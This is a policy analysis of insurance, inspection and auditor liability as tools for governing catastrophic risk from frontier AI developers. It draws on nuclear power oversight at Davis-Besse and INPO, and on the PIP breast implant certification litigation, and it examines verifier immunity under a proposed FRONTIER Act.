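Trout (2025) tries to explain in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* why insurance turned out so differently for boilers and cyberattacks. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, so it reduces harm overall only if the insurer's prevention efforts more than offset that hazard.

The first condition is that the company was taking too little care before it bought insurance. If a company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only make it less careful. A company may take too little care because it is unable to pay for the harm it could cause, expects a government rescue, is racing its competitors or is overconfident. Trout finds several of these problems at the frontier AI companies.

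The second condition is that the insurer can and will do something about it. Whether it can and will depends on the policyholder, the risk, the kind of insurer and the structure of the market. Fast-changing risks are harder to control, as cyber insurers discovered. Insurers that compete for business may underprice the risk or accept paperwork in place of real precautions. Trout concludes that insurance is most useful against catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than the company's customers, because customers would punish the company themselves by going elsewhere.

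For AI, Trout recommends a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Under his proposal, the law would make this cover compulsory and forbid pure captives. Trout was affiliated with AIUC when he wrote the article, but says the company did not fund the research.

Weil relies on competing insurers to price ordinary harms accurately and looks for other ways to deal with extreme ones. Trout would instead aim compulsory insurance at the extreme harms and use a single insurer. For an eligibility audit, Trout has the better argument about market structure, because competition rewards accurate pricing only if claims arrive often enough for insurers that misprice to lose money. But a developer unfairly refused cover by the single insurer would have nowhere else to go, so the scheme would need an independent appeal.

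### How a backstop weakens the insurer's incentive

A boiler insurer paid for most of the damage its inspectors could prevent. A backstop changes this by moving the largest losses to the state. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. Its insurer pays the first $500 million and the state pays the other $9.5 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, of which the insurer bears $5 million and the state $95 million.

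Now suppose an $8 million inspection would lead to repairs that cut the risk to 0.5%. Society would save $50 million a year, over six times the cost of the inspection. But the insurer would save only $2.5 million, so it would lose $5.5 million by inspecting. The developer has some reason of its own to avoid a disaster, but its premium would hardly fall, because the premium reflects only the insurer's part of the loss.

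Coinsurance can change the insurer's decision about whether to inspect. With a 15% share of the loss above its retention, the insurer would pay another $1.425 billion after a disaster, or $1.925 billion in all. Halving the risk would then save it about $9.6 million a year, enough to justify inspecting.

| What the insurer would pay after a $10 billion loss | Yearly saving from the inspection | Does it buy an $8 million inspection? |
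|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $50 million | Yes |
| The first $500 million | $2.5 million | No |
| The first $500 million and 15% of the rest | $9.6 million | Yes |
| The same, but the insurer has only $1 billion | $5 million | No |
| The first $2 billion | $10 million | Yes |

The 15% share is barely enough to make the insurer inspect. If the inspection cut the risk by 40% instead of half, it would save the insurer only $7.7 million, and the insurer would skip it. The insurer would also skip a better inspection that cost $20 million and saved society the same $50 million. The fourth row shows that coinsurance does little unless the insurer has the money to pay its share. If the insurer buys its own reinsurance for that share, the reason to inspect passes to the reinsurer.

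The US terrorism programme already uses coinsurance. Insurers pay a deductible based on their premiums and 20% of losses above it, and AI Frontiers describes the programme as an attempt to keep their "skin in the game". The evidence of moral hazard in the programme suggests a 20% share may not be enough, since the state pays most of the loss and charges nothing in advance.

To illustrate Weil's argument about overlapping risks, suppose the same developer also has a 5% yearly chance of a $300 million loss, which falls entirely on the insurer, and the $8 million inspection halves this risk too. The insurer saves another $7.5 million in expected losses, for a total of $10 million, so it now inspects even without coinsurance.

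But the insurer might find a cheaper inspection that prevents only the smaller losses. If that inspection costs $5 million, the insurer gains $2.5 million, compared with $2 million from the full inspection. It will choose the cheaper one, which does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. So Weil's overlap protects the state only if inspectors can't easily separate the checks that prevent ordinary claims from those that prevent disasters.

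An industry pool beneath the backstop would help more. If the developers together paid up to $13 billion above the insurer's retention, as nuclear operators do, the $10 billion loss would not reach the state. The inspection would save the pool $47.5 million a year, so the pool should be willing to buy it. Any one of six equal members would save only $7.9 million, slightly less than the inspection costs, and would rather let the others pay. A mutual could buy the inspection for all of them.

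The state could also charge for the backstop according to risk. In the example, a fair price would be $95 million a year without the inspection and $47.5 million with it, so whoever paid that price would want the inspection. But the state would have to know the risk to set the price, and the inspection is meant to measure that risk. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could share summary scores from classified tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private inspector could produce. Such scores would help both the state and the insurer set a price.

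Without a large pool or a price based on risk, the state has the strongest reason to pay for the inspection. It would save $47.5 million a year in return for reimbursing the insurer's full cost of $8 million. But it should not simply leave the work to the insurer. An insurer that receives $8 million for an inspection and saves only $2.5 million when the inspection succeeds has a reason to spend less on the work and keep the difference. The state would need to choose the inspector itself or repeat some of the insurer's checks.

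## Nuclear power: three sets of inspectors behind one public liability scheme

The US government has its own inspectors for nuclear reactors, so it doesn't have to rely on an insurer's inspections. Engineers from the insurers and reviewers from an institute that the operators fund examine the same reactors. The Price-Anderson Act covers liability for accidents with layers of private, industry and public money.

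The act uses the licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the inspections that go with it, in place of a separate eligibility audit. A company needs this licence to run a power reactor, and the licence obliges it to buy insurance and join the industry pool.

### Inspectors the plant cannot choose

The NRC hires its own inspectors, and a plant has no say in which ones it gets. Some of them, called resident inspectors, have offices at the plant. The agency has normally reassigned them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

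The plants pay for most of this, but through mandatory fees rather than a contract with an auditor. Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the law requires the agency to recover most of it from the companies it regulates. The NRC charges roughly $300 an hour for inspecting a particular plant. It divides most of the remaining cost among licence holders as an annual fee, about $5 million for a power reactor.

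Suppose, with invented totals, that the NRC must collect $600 million from 94 reactors and bills $150 million of it by the hour. The other $450 million comes from annual fees of about $4.8 million per reactor. If one troubled plant needs 2,000 more hours of inspection, it pays another $600,000, and every reactor's annual fee falls by about $6,400. The NRC still collects $600 million, so a strict inspector puts no fees at risk, and q is zero in the earlier condition, q × V > p × L.

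### The insurers' engineers

Plants must also carry private liability insurance, and the NRC lists American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) as the only pool that writes it. ANI's engineers visit plants to recommend ways to prevent losses and to collect information for setting rates, according to its *Engineering for Safety*. *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, describes this kind of engineering review as determining whether new nuclear projects go ahead.

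The plant pays for these visits through its premium, but it can't switch to a more lenient pool. Trout considers this a strength because a single pool selling compulsory cover can give unwelcome advice without losing customers.

The premium is probably a weak incentive. If a plant pays $1.5 million a year, a bad rating that adds 20% would cost it another $300,000 a year. When the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio stood idle for two years, its owner spent $348 million on replacement power, or nearly $480,000 a day. An owner deciding whether to stop a reactor for repairs would care far more about the lost electricity than the premium. The engineers' advice and the possibility of losing cover probably matter more than the price.

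### Peer reviewers and their secret grades

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, partly in response to the presidential commission on the accident. An early NRC national report calls the arrangement unusual because the industry oversees INPO but also gave it authority to press individual members for change. The utilities accepted this because one company's mistake affects them all.

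Members' dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each member has, supply most of INPO's budget of about $110 million, according to INPO's account of its own work in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Utility chief executives sit on INPO's board. Its vice president, Jeff Place, said in an interview that they expect INPO to be demanding (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

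INPO teams evaluate each plant about every two years. A full peer review has traditionally involved 18 to 25 experts, some borrowed from other utilities, who watch the staff at work and put operating crews through simulated emergencies. INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result to the utility's chief executive.

INPO's grades are confidential, and members may not use its information to gain a competitive advantage. This makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes. But INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual that insures utilities against damage to their own plants, which checks them for problems that could affect a member's insurability. A poor grade can also raise a member's premium, though outsiders can't measure the effect because the grades are secret.

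NEIL's members have good reason to care about one another's grades, because after heavy losses the mutual can demand up to ten times the annual premium from each member. AM Best, which rates insurers, reports that NEIL has never done so, and that each member must hold an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral. An AI mutual could copy the collateral rule, because a promise to share losses is worth little if the members cannot pay.

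INPO can take a complaint to a utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend the utility's membership. Because NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, a suspended utility might also have to find another property insurer. INPO's most famous success, which Trout cites from a 1996 book by Joseph Rees, came after the NRC had found operators asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and shut it down. INPO shared its unheeded warnings with the utility's board and the NRC, and the two top executives lost their jobs.

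Through INPO, a board also accredits each plant's training programs every six years, and the NRC accepts this accreditation as meeting its rule on training. Three of the five people who decide each case must come from outside the nuclear utilities. An AI scheme that used peer reviewers could require a similar majority of outsiders for any decision about access to public money.

| Inspector | Who chooses the inspector | How the plant pays | Who receives the findings |
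|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | NRC | Hourly and annual fees | Mostly public |
| ANI | The insurance pool | Liability premium | The pool and the plant |
| NEIL's engineers | The operators' mutual | Property premium | The mutual and the plant |
| INPO | INPO, with staff on loan from utilities | Membership dues | The utility and NEIL |

In every row, the plant pays for the inspection but does not choose the inspector. This supports the view that who selects the inspector matters more than who pays, provided that the inspections work.

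### Did inspection make reactors safer?

American reactors run better than they did in 1980, when they produced less than 60% of their maximum output. They have averaged around 90% since the early 2000s. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer and safety systems more reliable. Place cited two measures that INPO defines itself, telling Gallier that just under 70% of stations now need only INPO's lowest level of attention and that the industry has beaten its yearly targets for halving "consequential events" by 2030.

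It is much harder to say who deserves the credit. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together, along with new rules that focus on the largest risks. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, and the NRC inspected every plant, so there is no control group like the one in Gujarat. Trout cites commentators who find INPO very effective, but they rely on case histories.

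The absence of US meltdowns since 1979 is weak evidence that inspections reduce the risk, because meltdowns are rare in any case. If each reactor had a one in 5,000 chance of a meltdown every year, a fleet of 100 would have about a 41% chance of running for 45 years without one. If inspections halved that risk, the chance would be about 64%.

### A hole in the reactor lid

What happened at the Davis-Besse plant is better evidence about the inspectors than the clean record is, because there had been signs of trouble for years. In March 2002 workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water, and it had begun to bulge.

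GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditors, reports that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The NRC estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed. If backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The shutdown and repairs cost the owner, FirstEnergy, about $640 million.

The resident inspectors knew of most of the symptoms. Unexplained leakage of cooling water rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve the next year, but leakage continued at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute. The NRC didn't pursue it, because its limit was one gallon a minute. Engineers later estimated that the tube beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute.

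Workers also had to clean acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and the filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times. Some of the filters contained rust. A FirstEnergy official said that during refuelling in 2000 he showed a resident inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't recall seeing the report, and said he would not have considered the condition significant anyway.

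The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* adds that the senior resident inspector knew about acid on the lid but didn't tell his supervisor. The agency regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it asked fewer questions there and sent its scarce staff to plants with worse reputations. After the NRC introduced colour-coded ratings in 2000, the plant received only green, the best rating, until workers found the hole.

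FirstEnergy had even more evidence. In May 2001, while the lid was corroding, one of its engineers told an industry workshop about an earlier case of corrosion at the plant. One of the lessons the engineer listed was the failure to recognise red-brown boric acid as a sign of serious damage. The company's quality auditors had praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid without looking at the lid or the videotapes.

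INPO's reports are secret, so it is harder to know what its reviewers had noticed. The NRC's task force found that some third-party reviews mentioned the long history of leaks but failed to connect the symptoms, though that passage doesn't name the reviewers. There also seems to be no public account of what the insurers' engineers saw.

INPO's response suggests it had missed something. *INPO and Safety Culture* (Felgate, 2003) lists a working group, corrective actions and a plan to "better detect the symptoms" of a weak safety culture. INPO also told its members to identify and document long-term unexplained conditions.

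The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the NRC, the plant and the wider industry for not learning from earlier leaks. It also blamed the plant for neglecting safety problems and the NRC for failing to put together what it knew. The risk could have been recognized at the time. According to GAO, France had responded to cracked tubes with much more thorough inspections, and Japan had replaced the most vulnerable lids before finding any cracks in them.

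### Were the fees to blame?

Critics also fault the NRC for letting FirstEnergy delay an inspection of Davis-Besse shortly before the discovery. The operator of another plant had found dangerous cracks in 2001, and in August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to check for them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

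The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the cost to FirstEnergy (ENR, *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*). He also found "strong justification" for ordering an earlier shutdown (CBS News, *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*). NRC chairman Richard Meserve, replying for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), accepted one of the five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

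GAO couldn't tell whether the decision had been reasonable, because the NRC had no guidance for such cases and had recorded little of its reasoning. But GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even the NRC's own estimate was above the level of risk it generally accepts. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, blamed a recurring lack of effective oversight.

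FirstEnergy owed the NRC its annual fee whether or not Davis-Besse was running, so the delay in shutting the reactor down brought the agency no extra money. This weakens the case as an example for critics, who can cite it to argue that an agency funded by an industry's fees may come to see the industry as its customer. The staff were under pressure for other reasons, because the company had warned that an early shutdown would be costly and could cause power shortages in Ohio. The Inspector General's finding, which the NRC reproduced in its response, said that considering the cost fit the agency's goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on licensees.

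The reply is persuasive about the fees, because an agency funded by taxes would have faced the same warnings and could have had the same goal. But it doesn't show that the NRC was free of capture. Deciding in advance which findings suspend a developer's cover would help an AI backstop. GAO recommended such written guidance for shutting down reactors, and the NRC disagreed.

The NRC also relied on what the company told it. In 2005 it proposed $5.45 million in penalties, according to Good Jobs First, including $110,000 for the company's failure to provide complete and accurate information. The penalties totaled less than 1% of the cost of the shutdown and repairs. The NRC had also made outside assessments of the plant's safety culture a condition of restarting it, and it reviewed 20 independent assessments before deciding in 2009 that FirstEnergy had corrected its organizational problems.

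### When several inspectors miss the same thing

Adding inspectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three inspectors misses a serious problem 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only about 22% of the time. But suppose half of all serious problems are of a kind none of them recognises, and each inspector independently misses only 20% of the rest. Each still misses 60% overall, but all three now miss a problem just over 50% of the time.

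Davis-Besse looks more like the second case. The NRC and the industry both believed that acid on a hot lid would dry into harmless crystals, so the deposits didn't alarm them. In the early 1990s the advocacy group Public Citizen had compared INPO's plant evaluations with the NRC's. In a 1994 letter, the NRC concluded that the two bodies' overall assessments of Davis-Besse were in "substantial agreement". Two inspectors with the same training and assumptions will often agree even when they are wrong.

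The NRC also uses operating data that INPO collects. This saves work, but an error or gap in the data can mislead both organizations. An AI scheme would have the same weakness if the state, the insurer and the peer reviewers all relied on the developer's own incident log.

Inspectors also share a blind spot for plants with good reputations. Since 2021 INPO has alternated full peer reviews with visits whose size depends on a plant's record, and the basic team has only four people. It wants 90% of stations in its lowest category of attention by 2030. Continuous data from every plant may make up for the smaller teams. But nobody looked closely at Davis-Besse partly because the NRC trusted it as a "good performer", so a few plants, or AI developers, should be chosen at random for thorough inspections.

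When several inspectors cover the same plant, someone also needs to read all their findings together. At Davis-Besse, each symptom seemed minor or had an innocent explanation, and only the combination pointed to the lid. INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules, but a worrying pattern may not breach any. NEIL receives the full evaluations because its members' money is at stake. A public reinsurer of AI developers would have the same reason to demand full evaluations of them, even if the public never sees the results.

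### How far AI resembles nuclear power

In his paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes that AI developers alone should be liable, up to a cap and without proof of fault, for "Critical AI Occurrences". These include events that caused a catastrophe and events that easily could have. A nuclear version of that definition would cover the Davis-Besse incident, which released no radiation. If near misses were reported, inspectors could learn from them before a disaster.

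Trout expects insurers to study how accidents might happen, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules, possibly more effectively than public institutions could at present. The nuclear record can't support that comparison, because nuclear insurers have always worked alongside a regulator that can close a plant. Trout himself attributes INPO's success to a constant threat of government action, along with peer pressure, shared losses and a public reputation that any one operator could ruin.

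*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI. In response to criticism of comparisons with nuclear weapons, it specifies that its comparison is with civilian nuclear power, but it concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and developers may dispute what counts as an "AI incident". A release of radiation is much easier to identify than a model's contribution to a cyberattack.

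Nuclear technology is also more stable than AI. Most American reactors are decades old and belong to a few families of designs, so a fault in one is a warning about others. After dangerous cracks were found at a plant in South Carolina in 2001, the NRC and the industry sorted 69 reactors by how long and how hot they had run, and put 12, including Davis-Besse, in the two groups of greatest concern. AI developers change their models every few months, and an inspector has only a handful of companies to compare.

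Utilities mostly sell the same product, electricity, and many have no direct competitors. Even those that compete share lessons about safety. Companies designing new kinds of reactor are more like AI developers, and INPO has found them harder to work with. Place told Gallier that these companies want to protect their intellectual property and that INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements just to talk to some of them. A peer reviewer on loan from one AI company to another would raise much greater fears about intellectual property.

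A nuclear accident also ruins the operator's own plant. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, while insurers paid roughly $71 million in liability claims and legal costs. The owner and its property insurer would therefore want careful inspections even if nobody outside the plant could sue. An AI model can help cause a disaster without damaging the developer's computers, so a mutual like NEIL that covered only its members' own property would have little reason to inspect for that risk. A developers' mutual would have a comparable reason to be strict only if its members shared liability for harm to other people.

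## Liability for a negligent pass: the PIP breast implants and the immunity proposed for AI verifiers

Neither the NRC nor INPO had to pay for the corroded lid at Davis-Besse, but courts sometimes make a careless inspector pay for what it missed. The risk of such a payment is part of L, the penalty for a wrong pass, in the incentive condition q × V > p × L. Thousands of women sued a certifier after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, and their lawsuits show how uncertain the penalty is. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would remove most of the penalty for licensed AI verifiers.

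### Eight announced visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants in dozens of countries. EU law required it to have a certificate from a notified body, a private company that a national government has approved to assess medical devices. The manufacturer chose and paid the notified body, much as a developer would hire a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act. From 1997 PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company.

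TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's design file, which specified an approved medical silicone, and audited its quality system. PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed itself from industrial silicone. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from the inspectors. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008 in advance, which made the gel easier to hide. In those years TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

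Surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines regulator found the industrial silicone. PIP went into liquidation the same month. About 300,000 women had received its implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013, but neither he nor his company could compensate the women. PIP's liability insurance covered only those who had their operations in France, so the certifier was the main defendant with any money.

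### What a patient had to prove

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the scandal. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland for non-financial harm, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must usually show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than the law requires, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. Schmitt's loss was fairly clear. On causation, she argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it wasn't using the approved silicone. Duty and breach were harder to establish, because TÜV Rheinland's contract was with PIP and the EU directive didn't clearly require certifiers to read invoices.

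Germany's highest civil court asked the European Court of Justice what the directive required. The European court (2017) held that a certifier is not generally obliged to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier that has evidence of a faulty device must take all the steps needed to do its job properly. The barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court confirmed certifiers are there to protect patients but left national courts to decide whether patients can sue them.

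The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim that June because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason to be suspicious. Under this rule, a certifier is obliged to inspect invoices only when it has evidence of a problem, but it is unlikely to find that evidence without inspecting them. An AI verifier under the same rule would be safest from liability if it reviewed only the documents the developer handed over.

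### Ten years of contradictory rulings

French courts were hearing much larger cases. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* summed up the position on liability before the EU ruling as "yes" in France and "no" in Germany. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon had held TÜV Rheinland liable regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. Courts in both countries later changed their positions.

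| Date | Court | Outcome for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable, with provisional payments of €3,000 each to more than 1,600 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, in a second case | Liable, with provisional payments of €60 million to 20,000 women |
| June 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | Not liable to Schmitt |
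| October 2018 | French Court of Cassation | 2015 ruling annulled, new appeal ordered |
| February 2020 | German Federal Court of Justice | Certifiers can be liable in principle, and a health insurer's claim goes back to a lower court |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable for negligence, in a case with about 2,700 claimants |

The results differed partly because French and German law differ. The French civil code makes people liable for damage their fault causes, even if they owed the victim no special duty. German law is more restrictive, and the 2020 ruling mattered because the court accepted that the rules on certifiers exist partly to protect individual patients.

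The Paris judgment came 11 years after the fraud was discovered, and the courts still had to decide how much each woman should receive. The managers who decided in 1998 to announce every visit could hardly have predicted this. A penalty that may arrive two decades later, and that depends on which court hears the case, deters much less than a prompt, certain penalty of the same size.

The EU fixed the inspection problem more directly, with a 2017 regulation on medical devices that requires certifiers to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. The European Commission now proposes to abolish most of these visits. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, objects in *Medizinprodukte* that this would endanger patients. Its members earn money from the visits, but after PIP they also have good reason to want them.

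### Why courts limit an auditor's duty to outsiders

English and American courts have been wary of letting outsiders sue auditors. The leading American case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had approved a balance sheet that put the net worth of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, at about $1 million, although the company was insolvent. The firm supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not which lenders. Ultramares lent Stern money and lost it when the company collapsed.

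Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold the accountants liable for negligence, reasoning that a single careless mistake could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In the PIP case, for example, if all 300,000 women had received the €40,000 that Schmitt asked for, the bill would have been €12 billion, about six times TÜV Rheinland's yearly revenue.

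Cardozo let Ultramares pursue a claim for fraud. Accountants may be liable to anyone they deceive if they certify that they have checked the books when they have not, or if their grounds for certifying the books are too flimsy for genuine belief. Under that rule, an AI verifier that signed a report without running its tests could be liable even to people with whom it had no contract.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a similar approach in *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* in 1990. Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and later taken it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo said it had lost more than £400,000. The judges held that the audit's purpose was to help shareholders supervise the company's managers, so the auditor owed no duty to someone using the accounts to decide whether to buy shares. A claimant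 must show that the harm was foreseeable, that the relationship with the auditor was close enough, and that imposing a duty would be fair, just and reasonable.

Both cases concerned lost money, and courts are usually more sympathetic to injured people. In 1995 the House of Lords rejected a claim for about $5.7 million of cargo lost when a ship sank, although a surveyor had allowed it to sail with a temporary repair to its cracked hull. But in 1998 the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as airworthy owed a duty to a passenger hurt in a crash. An AI catastrophe that killed people would therefore give the victims a stronger case against the verifier than one that caused only financial losses.

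### Could a public reinsurer sue more easily?

A reinsurer that had relied on an eligibility audit would be in a better position than Ultramares was. In *Glanzer v. Shepard*, decided nine years earlier, a seller of beans had hired public weighers and asked them to send a copy of their certificate to the buyer, who paid according to the certified weight. The weighers overstated the weight, and the buyer overpaid by $1,261. Cardozo held the weighers liable to the buyer because the buyer's use of the certificate was the whole point of the weighing.

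An eligibility audit resembles the weighing of the beans in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, because the auditor knows who will rely on the report and for what decision. If the scheme caps its payments, the auditor also knows the most that the reinsurer could lose. With one claimant and one period of cover, Cardozo's objection to indeterminate liability in *Ultramares* has little force. The members of an industry pool could make a similar argument if the scheme's rules named them as users of the audit.

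Causation would also be easier to prove for the reinsurer than for an injured stranger. The reinsurer would need to show that an honest fail would have kept the developer out of the scheme, so it would have paid nothing. The stranger would have to show that the fail would have prevented the disaster, which is difficult if a developer that fails can release its model anyway, without cover.

The reinsurer's argument would be weaker if, as Trout believes, the government would have rescued the victims anyway. An auditor could then reply that an honest failing grade would have saved taxpayers nothing. The auditor could also blame the reinsurer for ignoring warnings, as Gujarat's pollution board ignored its audit reports.

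A scheme can avoid most of these disputes by making the auditor sign a contract with the reinsurer as well as the developer. The contract could define the duty of care, fix a maximum payment, and set the sum due if a back-check finds a false report. It couldn't easily set these terms for strangers, who can't negotiate before they are hurt.

### Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would block nearly all of these claims. Section 5(q) makes a verifier immune from all claims for loss relating to "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The verifier only needs to have held a licence at the time of the assessment, so it keeps its immunity for earlier work even if the Under Secretary later revokes the licence because the verifier's plan was misleading.

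The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A claimant must show that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. A verifier that skipped half its tests, hoping that no harm would result, would probably be reckless, and recklessness does not meet this standard.

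The claimant must prove all this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. A verifier that followed the bill's rules and the Under Secretary's guidance can't be guilty of wilful misconduct. The claimant can't demand the verifier's documents until the verifier has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. Since the bill exempts assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, the claimant may have to begin with only the redacted public version.

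The vaccine law comes with a federal fund for people seriously injured by the products. Section 5 uses the law's definition of misconduct but does not create a fund.

| Claimant | Claim for negligence under ordinary law | Claim under section 5(q) |
|---|---|---|
| Person injured in a catastrophe | Possible, and stronger than a claim for lost money | Only for wilful misconduct |
| Business that lost property or income | Difficult | None |
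| Public reinsurer or industry pool | Good, if the audit was for its use | None |
| Developer that received a wrong fail | Depends on its contract with the verifier | Immunity doesn't apply |

The last row is odd because it means a verifier could be sued for being too strict but hardly ever for being too lenient. A developer that loses sales because of an unfairly harsh report has not suffered a loss from a catastrophe, so section 5(q) doesn't stop it from suing. Verifiers can try to exclude such claims in their contracts, but a developer with several verifiers to choose from may refuse to sign.

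The immunity also depends on the amount of damage, because the bill counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion. A negligent verifier might be immune if an incident caused $1.1 billion in damage but have to defend a lawsuit if it caused $900 million. Lawyers would argue about cases near that threshold, since the immunity extends to losses "relating to" a catastrophic risk.

The immunity in section 5(q) doesn't cover the unlicensed firms that do the yearly compliance audit, so they would have less legal protection than licensed verifiers for easier work. The bill is also unclear about whether specialist subcontractors are immune. They take on all of the verifier's obligations for the work they do, but the immunity refers only to a licensed IVO.

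Trahan's revised bill may treat immunity differently. Hashim and colleagues do not mention whether its verifiers would remain immune.

The state proposals mostly protect the developer instead. Claimants can usually overcome a presumption like the one in Ohio's HB 628 with enough evidence, so it would make suing a verified developer harder but not impossible. Brundage and colleagues discuss conditional safe harbours, which give legal protection only while the holder meets stated requirements. A verifier's safe harbour could require it to run every test in its plan, keep its records and cooperate with back-checks. Under section 5(q), a verifier that does none of this keeps its immunity from almost every claim.

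### Would anyone do the work without immunity?

Fathom wants the bill to create a competitive marketplace of verifiers, and immunity would make it easier to recruit them. Suppose a developer pays an honest verifier $5 million a year. Each year the developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $5 billion of damage, and a court would then have a 20% chance of holding the verifier liable, perhaps unfairly. The verifier's expected liability is $10 million a year, twice its fee, so a sensible company would decline the job.

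In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act removed a rule that had shielded rating agencies from liability for ratings that appeared in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies then refused to let issuers use their ratings in those documents. SEC rules required a rating there for bonds backed by loans such as car loans, so sales of new ones stopped. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce the requirement, and the liability never took effect in practice. Congress had in effect let three firms veto their own liability, and AI verifiers would have the same power in a market with only two or three of them.

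Supporters of immunity also warn that auditors who can be sued will fail everyone. This is a real danger with an assigned auditor, who loses no business by being harsh and so would have reason to fail any developer it doubted, including many that met the standard. Letting developers appeal to a second assigned auditor would help, as would a clear rule that an auditor who competently follows the published procedure isn't negligent. When developers choose the auditor, competition for clients encourages leniency, and some fear of lawsuits would help counter it.

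Judgment-proof verifiers, which could not pay the full damages, might still enter the market, contrary to the argument that no one would. Suppose a small verifier has $30 million in assets and $40 million of insurance. With the same probabilities, its expected liability is $140,000 a year, including a fair premium for the insurance. A large accounting firm that could pay the full $5 billion would have an expected liability of $10 million a year. The small verifier could therefore charge nearly $10 million a year less for the same work.

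Removing the immunity, with no other change, would probably drive away the firms that could afford to compensate victims and leave the work to firms that could not.

### When the auditor is judgment-proof

If the small verifier negligently passed a developer that then caused the $5 billion loss, the verifier's $70 million would cover 1.4% of the damage. A person with a $1 million claim would receive $14,000, before legal fees. The developer's insurance, the industry pool and the backstop would have to provide almost all of the compensation, with or without section 5(q).

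The stronger reason to hold auditors liable is therefore to make them careful, but lawsuits alone do little to achieve that either. Suppose the verifier knows that a pass is wrong, the chance of a catastrophe during the year is 1%, and victims would then have a 50% chance of winning in court because the audit was bad. The verifier has a 0.5% chance of losing its own $30 million, an expected penalty of $150,000. In the earlier example, an honest fail would cost it $15 million in expected fees.

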